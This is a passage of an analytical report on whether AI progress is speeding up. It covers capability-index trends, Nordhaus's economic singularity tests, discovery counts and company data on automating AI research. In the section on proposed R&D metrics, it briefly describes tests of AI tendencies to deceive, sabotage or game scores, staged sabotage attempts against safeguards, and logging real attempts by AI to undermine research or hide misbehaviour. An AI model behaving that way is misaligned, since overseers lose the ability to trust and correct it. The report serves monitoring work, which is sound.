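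On a fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. But the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

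Progress in 2026 has stayed close to the faster rate. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about 16 points a year. Public models' scores show no clear second change in slope.

### Could the index warn of a singularity?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 54% in the worst conditions.

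Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress doubles in speed during a given period. In 100 such periods, a method that caught every real doubling would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide when to investigate further. Their alarm required progress to at least double in speed, so it would have narrowly missed the 1.95-fold change that they found in 2024.

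Epoch's published forecasts, which give a 90% range for the next record-setting model's score, offer another way to check for acceleration. If the frontier had been exactly on trend on 9 June 2026 and then started rising twice as fast, it would not have left this range until about 12 November, five months later. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the old trend predicted 165.3 and the doubled rate would have given 168.6. Astra scored 167, almost exactly halfway between the two.

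The index could rise at a constant rate while the length of task that AI can complete grows exponentially. This would happen if every five-point gain doubled that length, known as the time horizon.

The slope also combines the effects of computing power and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would account for a little over half of the frontier's annual rise, though their range runs from under a fifth to about nine-tenths. If AI began to speed up work on algorithms just as growth in computing power slowed, the slope could stay the same.

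**Training toward the tests.** The index can also exaggerate progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which makes it harder for companies to report only their best results but doesn't stop them from training on similar problems.

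Naam uses the five-point rule to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, models working without human help reached 80% only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. The OpenAI figure covers January to July, mostly before Sol's release, and Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. Even so, a sixteenfold gap is a good reason not to treat an index score as a measure of how much research AI can do alone.

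Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of base models, a measure that depends less on the choice of benchmarks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, in this case before developers train it further. Tracking it would miss most of the gains from teaching models to reason, because those come from the later training.

**Revised scores.** Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the table Epoch published with its data to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September 2026 data. Gemini's score fell by 0.9 points between the two datasets, equal to more than three weeks of progress at the current rate. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause revisions, because few models do well on them at first and Ho and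 colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

The scale has also changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave a score of 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the later table gives that score to GPT-5 at high effort. If the high setting performs better, this change makes every gain look slightly smaller. Comparing rates within one edition of the index is therefore a safer way to check for acceleration. The difference between Epoch's 15.5 points a year in one analysis and 14 in another is not evidence of a slowdown.

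**Missing models.** The index mostly covers models that outsiders can test, so it would probably miss the earliest signs of self-acceleration. Epoch's September data doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected organisations. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model roughly on Epoch's trend, although it was well ahead on Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Globaia, METR later found a steeper slope on Anthropic's version, mainly because it included newer unreleased models.

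If companies delayed releases or kept their best models for their own research, the public frontier would flatten even if internal progress was speeding up. A regulator using the index as a warning would need results for unreleased models, preferably on private tests the companies could not train for.

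## Signs in the economy and in the rate of discovery

Benchmark scores can mislead when developers train for the tests or keep their best models private, but economists can look for other evidence. If AI were taking over a large share of the world's work, it should change how fast output grows, who earns the income and what firms invest in, all of which governments have measured for decades. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, turned this idea into a set of tests. He wanted a "running scoreboard" to show whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating.

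### Why better computers need not mean faster growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, yet productivity growth did not speed up. Nordhaus argues that this is because people still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The long-run effect on growth depends on how easily information technology can replace these other goods and inputs.

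Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace labour with computing. It is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of computing relative to labour when the relative price of computing falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a larger share of their budget on computing as it gets cheaper. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, even though firms use more computing.

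Suppose a firm splits its spending equally between computing and labour, and the relative price of computing then halves again and again.

| Elasticity | Computing per hour of labour, after one halving | Computing's share of spending, after one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times as much | 54% | 85% |

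The effect of further progress in computing depends on computing's share. If computing improves by 10% a year and nothing else improves, overall productivity grows by about 10% times that share. After ten halvings, this growth is 8.5% a year with an elasticity of 1.25, but 0.3% with an elasticity of 0.5, because labour then holds growth back however good computers become.

Growth can exceed 10% because firms can also use output to build more computing capital. Once that capital does nearly all the work, Nordhaus's model reduces to:

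growth of output = h + s × (Y / K)

Here *h* is the rate at which computing capital improves, *s* is the share of output that firms invest, and *Y/K* is output per unit of capital, which also grows at rate *h*. Suppose *h* is 10%, *s* is 20% and *Y/K* starts at 0.5. Output grows by 20% in the first year. *Y/K* doubles about every seven years, so growth reaches 30% after seven years, 50% after 14 and 90% after 21. The growth rate rises without limit, but output is still finite at every date, so this is not a singularity in Ord's mathematical sense. Nordhaus instead uses a practical threshold of economic growth above 20% a year.

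He simulated an economy with a constant workforce, 10% annual improvement and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rose ever faster, although almost all income eventually went to the owners of capital.

The Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes." In Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI raises the rate of innovation. Nordhaus's version develops over decades as computing gradually takes over the economy, so his tests would have plenty of time to detect it, but they might give much less warning of an intelligence explosion.

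### The tests and their first results

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. He added one for consumers, who could also cause an acceleration by shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes rapidly cheaper.

| Test | What a coming singularity predicts | Nordhaus's reading in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods with fast-falling prices | Negative: slight shift the other way |
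| Productivity growth | Rises | Negative: slight downward trend since 1949 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Positive: up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Negative: annual fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% |
| Capital relative to output | Rises rapidly | Negative: fell slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Positive, but slow |
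| Wage growth | Rises | Negative: slowed after 2000 |

The two share tests were the only ones with positive results, and Nordhaus thought they were perhaps the most useful because errors in measuring prices hardly affect them. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. He projected that this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near." The 2021 journal version, whose introduction appears in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), reaches the same tentative conclusion and presents the tests as early warnings.

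Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of the value of new digital products. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and that any benefit to them should appear in their own measured productivity. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus wrote that even if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, the error for the whole economy would be only 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of 10), which would be large enough to matter. But he considered 10 points an extreme upper bound, and he estimated separately that counting free internet services would add only about 0.04 points a year.

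### What the 2025 and 2026 figures show

**Productivity.** American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

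We can learn little from a single quarter's growth figure. The Bureau first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1%. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the difference between the two periods.

Faster productivity growth can also come from a slowdown in hiring. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Firms may simply have been cutting excess hours left over from the pandemic. Growth in capital input also fell, whereas it should rise if firms are replacing workers with machines on a large scale. The best evidence for an AI effect comes from the technology industry. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics,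 quoted in Fortune (2026), attributes much of the sector's productivity growth to AI because its output has risen while employment has fallen.

**Capital's share.** Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The remaining 47% is capital's share as Nordhaus defined it. At the 0.47 points a year he used for his projection, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so the record low barely changes his projected date.

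**Wages.** Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, so the wage test is still negative.

The most systematic rerun of Nordhaus's tests is *Tracking the economic singularity*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates every month. It keeps three of his indicators and adds nine. For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values expected if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as "mild evidence" of a transformation, and one above 95% counts as "strong evidence."

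| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how far production depends on capital alone |

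Six of the twelve indicators show mild or strong evidence, whereas about two would do so by chance if nothing had changed and the simulations were right. However, several of the indicators measure closely related things, and both "strong" results continue trends that predate modern AI. The researchers chose to count persistent trends as evidence, which makes sense for judging how automated the economy has become but makes the tracker less useful for judging whether AI has recently changed the economy's course. The lab itself sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

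### An investment boom without faster output

All six positive readings concern investment, income shares, interest rates or electricity. Output and productivity growth remain neutral. An AI investment boom would produce this pattern before it led to any general acceleration, or if it never led to one.

The five biggest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They estimate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending. The spending is good evidence of what the firms expect, but it doesn't show that they are right. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match.

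Stanford's measures of dependence on capital come closer to tracking what could make growth accelerate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines. The lab therefore traces payments through the whole supply chain to estimate what share of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital. That share would be 100% if machines could reproduce themselves without human labour, but it has been flat or falling slightly.

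Prices are harder to interpret. Nordhaus expected the price of capital goods to fall ever faster as a singularity approached. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. This is a negative result on Nordhaus's test, but Todd sees a possible sign of take-off, because customers bid up the price of scarce chips when AI can do more valuable work. He puts the rent of one leading chip at about $2 an hour, and thinks the rent could move towards a typical white-collar wage of $50 an hour if AI could fully replace a remote worker.

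Economists also disagree about interest rates. Nordhaus expected them to fall towards zero, but the Stanford researchers expect them to rise. They also dropped his test of capital relative to output because the ratio could move in either direction. Anyone monitoring these indicators should decide in advance which direction counts as a warning, or they could make almost any result fit their expectations.

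AI companies' revenue is easier to interpret, and Todd calls it the hardest measure to game because customers are spending their own money. Excluding Google's Gemini, he estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But this acceleration may partly reflect a changing mix of companies. If one company has $90 million in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has $10 million and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thinks something similar happened as Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year, caught up with OpenAI.

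### Counting discoveries

Better AI can affect the rate of discovery before it affects the wider economy. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of new discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms. It looked for a change in the slope of each series, and marked January 2026 as one date when AI's effects might start to show. Unlike Epoch's analysis of its own index, the study did not formally test for a break. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

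| Series | Earlier record | Latest figures | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June 2026 | Dramatic acceleration |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August 2026 | Dramatic acceleration |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August 2026 | Dramatic acceleration |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August 2026 | Dramatic acceleration |
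| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July 2026 | Dramatic, but a poor measure of discovery |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems | 13 solved in 2019–2025 | Up to 3 more since December 2025 | Possible acceleration |
| Speed record for training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 2.59 seconds | About 23% faster, set by AI | Unclear |
| Stockfish chess program | About 50 Elo points a year | No change | No acceleration |
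| Gurobi optimisation software | 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% faster in 2022–2025 | No 2026 release yet | No acceleration |

**Cyber security.** The rise in reported flaws is too large and widespread to be due to chance, but the share that can be attributed to AI varies. METR confirmed that AI discovered 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, whereas only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws showed any sign of AI involvement. People may be using AI without saying so, or they may be spending more on finding flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free access to its Mythos model for finding and fixing them.

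The number of discoveries can also rise faster than their importance. Severe flaws generally increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second figure may still rise.

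**Mathematics.** In 2026, AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved with a counterexample. The conjecture was one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set for the 21st century. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration, and a rough calculation on Green's list supports this. Mathematicians had been solving just under two of his problems a year, so about one solution would be expected between December and mid-August. At that rate, the chance of three or more solutions in the period is about one in nine.

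Counting papers is easier, but it measures activity more than discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on the preprint server arXiv and found that the number of papers was growing fastest in AI. Individual papers did not seem to contain more results, and errors in mathematical theorems had not declined. Output per author had risen, but mostly because more people shared credit for each paper.

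**Algorithms.** This group matters most for self-acceleration, but METR found no clear break in any of the seven series. This surprised METR because in January 2026 a research team had used a simple model to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. AI had also made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, but these accounted for only a small share of the total progress.

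Some of these series could hardly have shown a break by August. Gurobi releases results only once a year, and researchers have improved the best known bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices only six times since 2010. Stockfish's lack of acceleration is more informative because testers measure every development version, but improving a chess program is only distantly related to improving AI.

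Secrecy is a bigger problem. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to keep algorithmic discoveries to themselves, and METR thinks they may be making more of them than the public record shows. OpenAI, for example, has announced that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model can help build advanced language models. Such limits may be sensible, but they hold back public discoveries that would reveal an acceleration.

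### Are economic signs too late to be useful?

AI progress shows up in economy-wide statistics only after several delays. Firms must first adopt the technology and learn to use it well. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Statisticians then need time to collect and revise the figures. If productivity growth doubled from 2% to 4% on 1 January, Stanford's one-year average would not reach 4% until the end of December. By comparison, AI research speeds up tenfold in about 17 months in the scenario Chan and colleagues calculated.

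Nordhaus was more optimistic and expected the warning signs to leave people enough time to consider how society should change. That is reasonable in his model, where capital takes decades to displace labour. It would not hold if AI systems first sped up research inside a few companies, because those companies are too small a part of the economy for the change to affect national productivity.

Economic statistics are a useful check on claims that AI has already transformed work, because no AI company can raise national productivity by training a model on test questions. If a company announced that its models could do most office jobs but productivity growth stayed near 2%, people would have good reason to ask whether the models were less capable than claimed or firms had been slow to adopt them. But unchanged productivity growth would be weak evidence that AI research was not accelerating.

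The right indicator depends on the decision. Governments can use wages and labour's share of income to plan taxes and benefits, since those policies respond to economic effects. A regulator deciding whether a company should train its next model needs a faster indicator, such as discovery counts, which the cyber security figures show can change within months. To make the algorithmic series equally useful, regulators would need companies to report their unpublished improvements, including how much each one saved and how much of the work AI did.

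## What AI companies measure about automating their own research

AI companies can record how their staff spend their time, how their chips are used and how often work done by AI is faulty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for companies to track. The project came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

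### Three targets and fourteen metrics

The metrics cover three things. The extent of automation is the share of AI R&D that AI systems carry out, from suggesting ideas to running experiments and analysing the results. The pace of progress includes how fast AI as a whole is advancing and whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's work for errors.

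A company has to measure all three because none of them determines the others. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up progress if researchers still had to wait for computing power. Automation could also narrow or widen the oversight gap. AI frees up time for checking and leaves detailed logs, but it can produce more work than people can check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

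| Group | Metric | What the company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI R&D tests | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas to test |
| Experimental | Comparisons with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
| Experimental | Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its safeguards catch |
| Experimental | Misalignment tests | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or game its score |
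| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| Survey | Staff views | How staff use AI and how much they think it helps |
| Survey | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as what to train or release |
| Operational | Researcher time | Hours that staff spend on each activity |
| Operational | Defect rates | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of oversight |
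| Operational | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research or hide misbehaviour |
| Organisational | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Organisational | Compute distribution | Share of compute that goes to each research activity |
| Organisational | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all AI R&D spending |
| Organisational | Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval |

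Chan, Padarath and colleagues found that the existing data came mainly from benchmarks, most of them in software engineering. They found little data on the consequences of automation, such as how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They suggest that governments collect the most commercially sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

### What the metrics show in combination

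If AI takes over work from people, compute should make up a growing share of the research budget. But this capital share also rises when a company simply pays for a larger training run. The distribution of compute can distinguish the two cases. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research, then increases its compute spending by $600 million:

| | Pay ($m) | Training compute ($m) | Running AI for staff ($m) | Capital share | Staff use as share of compute |
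|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 500 | 100 | 60% | 17% |
| After, with a larger training run | 400 | 1,100 | 100 | 75% | 8% |
| After, with more AI agents | 400 | 500 | 700 | 75% | 58% |

The capital share rises to 75% either way, but the money goes to AI systems that help with research only in the last row. In practice the categories overlap, because reinforcement learning also involves running models at length. Companies would need to classify their compute consistently before anyone could compare them.

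OpenAI has published one small piece of such data. In August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Anyone who saw only the Astra figure would have badly overestimated how much the restrictions slowed OpenAI's training.

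Defect rates are also easier to interpret alongside records of researchers' time. Suppose 2% of AI-generated work is faulty after a full review and 8% after a light one. If the share that gets only a light review rises from 20% to 70%, the overall defect rate nearly doubles, from 3.2% to 6.2%, even though the AI is no worse. This is why the metric separates work by level of oversight. Time records would then show whether researchers were cutting back on review or had too much to review. Companies would have to install time-tracking software to collect these records, which raises privacy concerns.

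Chan, Padarath and colleagues also pair AI's role in high-stakes decisions with the reliability of its work. A company might reasonably give AI a larger role in these decisions if its work were becoming more reliable, but the same change would be alarming if defects were rising.

### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closest to measuring the extent of automation directly. It grades the company's AI R&D work by how large a role Claude plays. At the grade Anthropic labels AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it is in charge but people still supervise. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

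Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades. That makes it practical to grade a very large amount of work, but a model may overestimate how much another Claude model contributed. The trend could also shift if Anthropic changed the grading model between months. Independent people could check for both problems by grading a sample of the same work without seeing the model's grades.

A share of work is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but those took one hour each and the other 74 took ten, Claude would have led only about 3% of the hours. The total can grow too. If people still do the 100 tasks they did before, and Claude leads 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have tried, Claude's share is 26% even though it has replaced no human work. Those extra tasks might be valuable, or they might be the least important ones.

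Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of grading. It is good evidence that Anthropic's staff now give AI much larger pieces of work, but weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes.

### How much of the code AI writes

Companies more often report the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts that share at over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google. These figures are easy to collect but are a poor measure of how much work AI has saved. AI's share would be 80%, for example, if people wrote as much code as before and AI added four times that amount.

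Anthropic also reported that each contributor now merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. If AI wrote 80% of that code, people would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as they used to, which is hard to believe. Probably either AI's share is well above 80% or the two figures cover different periods or groups of staff.

In a July 2026 item in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The size of the gain depends on how much extra code helps research. In one common type of model, multiplying the amount of code by 8 multiplies research output by 8ᵃ, where *a* is between 0 and 1, so research output grows less than the amount of code. Output doubles if *a* is one third but rises by only 23% if *a* is one tenth. The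 calculation also assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose much less. When firms used AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Anthropic has also found that as Claude writes more of its code, progress is limited by how fast people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

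### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. It supported the claim with several measurements from inside the company:

- By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used over $600 of AI agents a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000.
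- Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- Researchers asked for less technical help from colleagues, and one team stopped holding its help sessions altogether.

Most of these figures measure how much AI is used. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times more agent time produces 3.1 times more science. An agent can run for hours without making progress. OpenAI warns that its computing power had grown significantly, which could also explain the extra experiments. It also warns that the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit the pace of research.

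Success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim because an intern works under direction. But success on tasks shorter than a day can't show that the system handles tasks lasting several days, which is the demanding part of the definition.

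In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report.

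| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Because the range is so wide, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. The average for monitoring and serving tasks would be 52% if researchers delegated equal numbers of each, but 63% if monitoring made up 70% of them. OpenAI acknowledges that part of its reported improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes. The average could also understate improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length.

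Spending on agents rose faster than their success. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its public prices, but spending on this scale would noticeably raise the capital share of research. OpenAI also reports that staff time recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, which provides some of the data for the researcher-time metric. OpenAI's headline findings don't include a defect rate.

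*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's trend line. Epoch's line starts in 2024, however, and its public scores since GPT-5 have risen almost as fast as OpenAI's internal ones, so the difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up out of public view.

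### Who has the ideas?

Coding agents mainly help researchers carry out ideas, so companies also try to measure who comes up with the ideas. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

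Anthropic has tested judgement more directly by comparing the next step a model suggests in a research session with the one a person chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's suggestion was better than the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If those figures are right, models can already improve on many of a researcher's small decisions.

AI agents did much worse in a longer test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a Princeton-led experiment that gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor data. Both agents left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

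Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents' mistakes built up over days, so they would not appear in a test of single steps. An agent could choose well at most steps and still waste a week by sticking with the wrong project.

### Real tasks and benchmark horizons

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks with clear instructions. The companies' data allow a similar estimate for the work their researchers delegate to AI. Naam made this estimate in November 2026, using figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and compared the results with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. METR had not measured most of the latest models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons.

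At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated that the best models available on 1 September should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By these ratios, agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and agents at Google do so on tasks that take about 9 minutes.

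*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." It adds that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. His 26.7 hours is much longer than the longest 80% horizon on METR's tracker in October, which was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the 133-fold gap between his figure and OpenAI's 12 minutes may therefore come from the conversion. But 3.1 hours is still about 15 times as long as 12 minutes, so the conversion is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

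Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, which makes this hard to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), even METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is confused or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to about 10, while the 50% horizon would fall by only about a third. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a fivefold gap, but not easily a 33-fold one.

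The 50% horizon is therefore a useful check on Naam's other claim, that real-world progress is much slower than forecast. He bases this on the 80% horizon, which grew slowly between June and October. Both horizons can be roughly calculated from OpenAI's four success rates by treating the two ranges of task length as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting the same type of curve that METR uses.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
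|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's recent trend, but the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported on, though they are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. Naam seems right that agents are far less reliable in real research than benchmarks suggest. His argument that they are improving slowly is weaker, because it depends on choosing the 80% success rate.

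The 80% figure better indicates how much work can go unchecked, but the 50% figure matters more for research speed if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to spot, since a researcher can run several attempts and keep the best. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that failures are often hard to spot, because work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

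### Why self-reported uplift misleads

Uplift is how many times as much a person or team produces with AI as without it. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people to estimate it, and their estimates are usually high. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and gentic.news reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times their usual output with Mythos Preview.

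Developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' error is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

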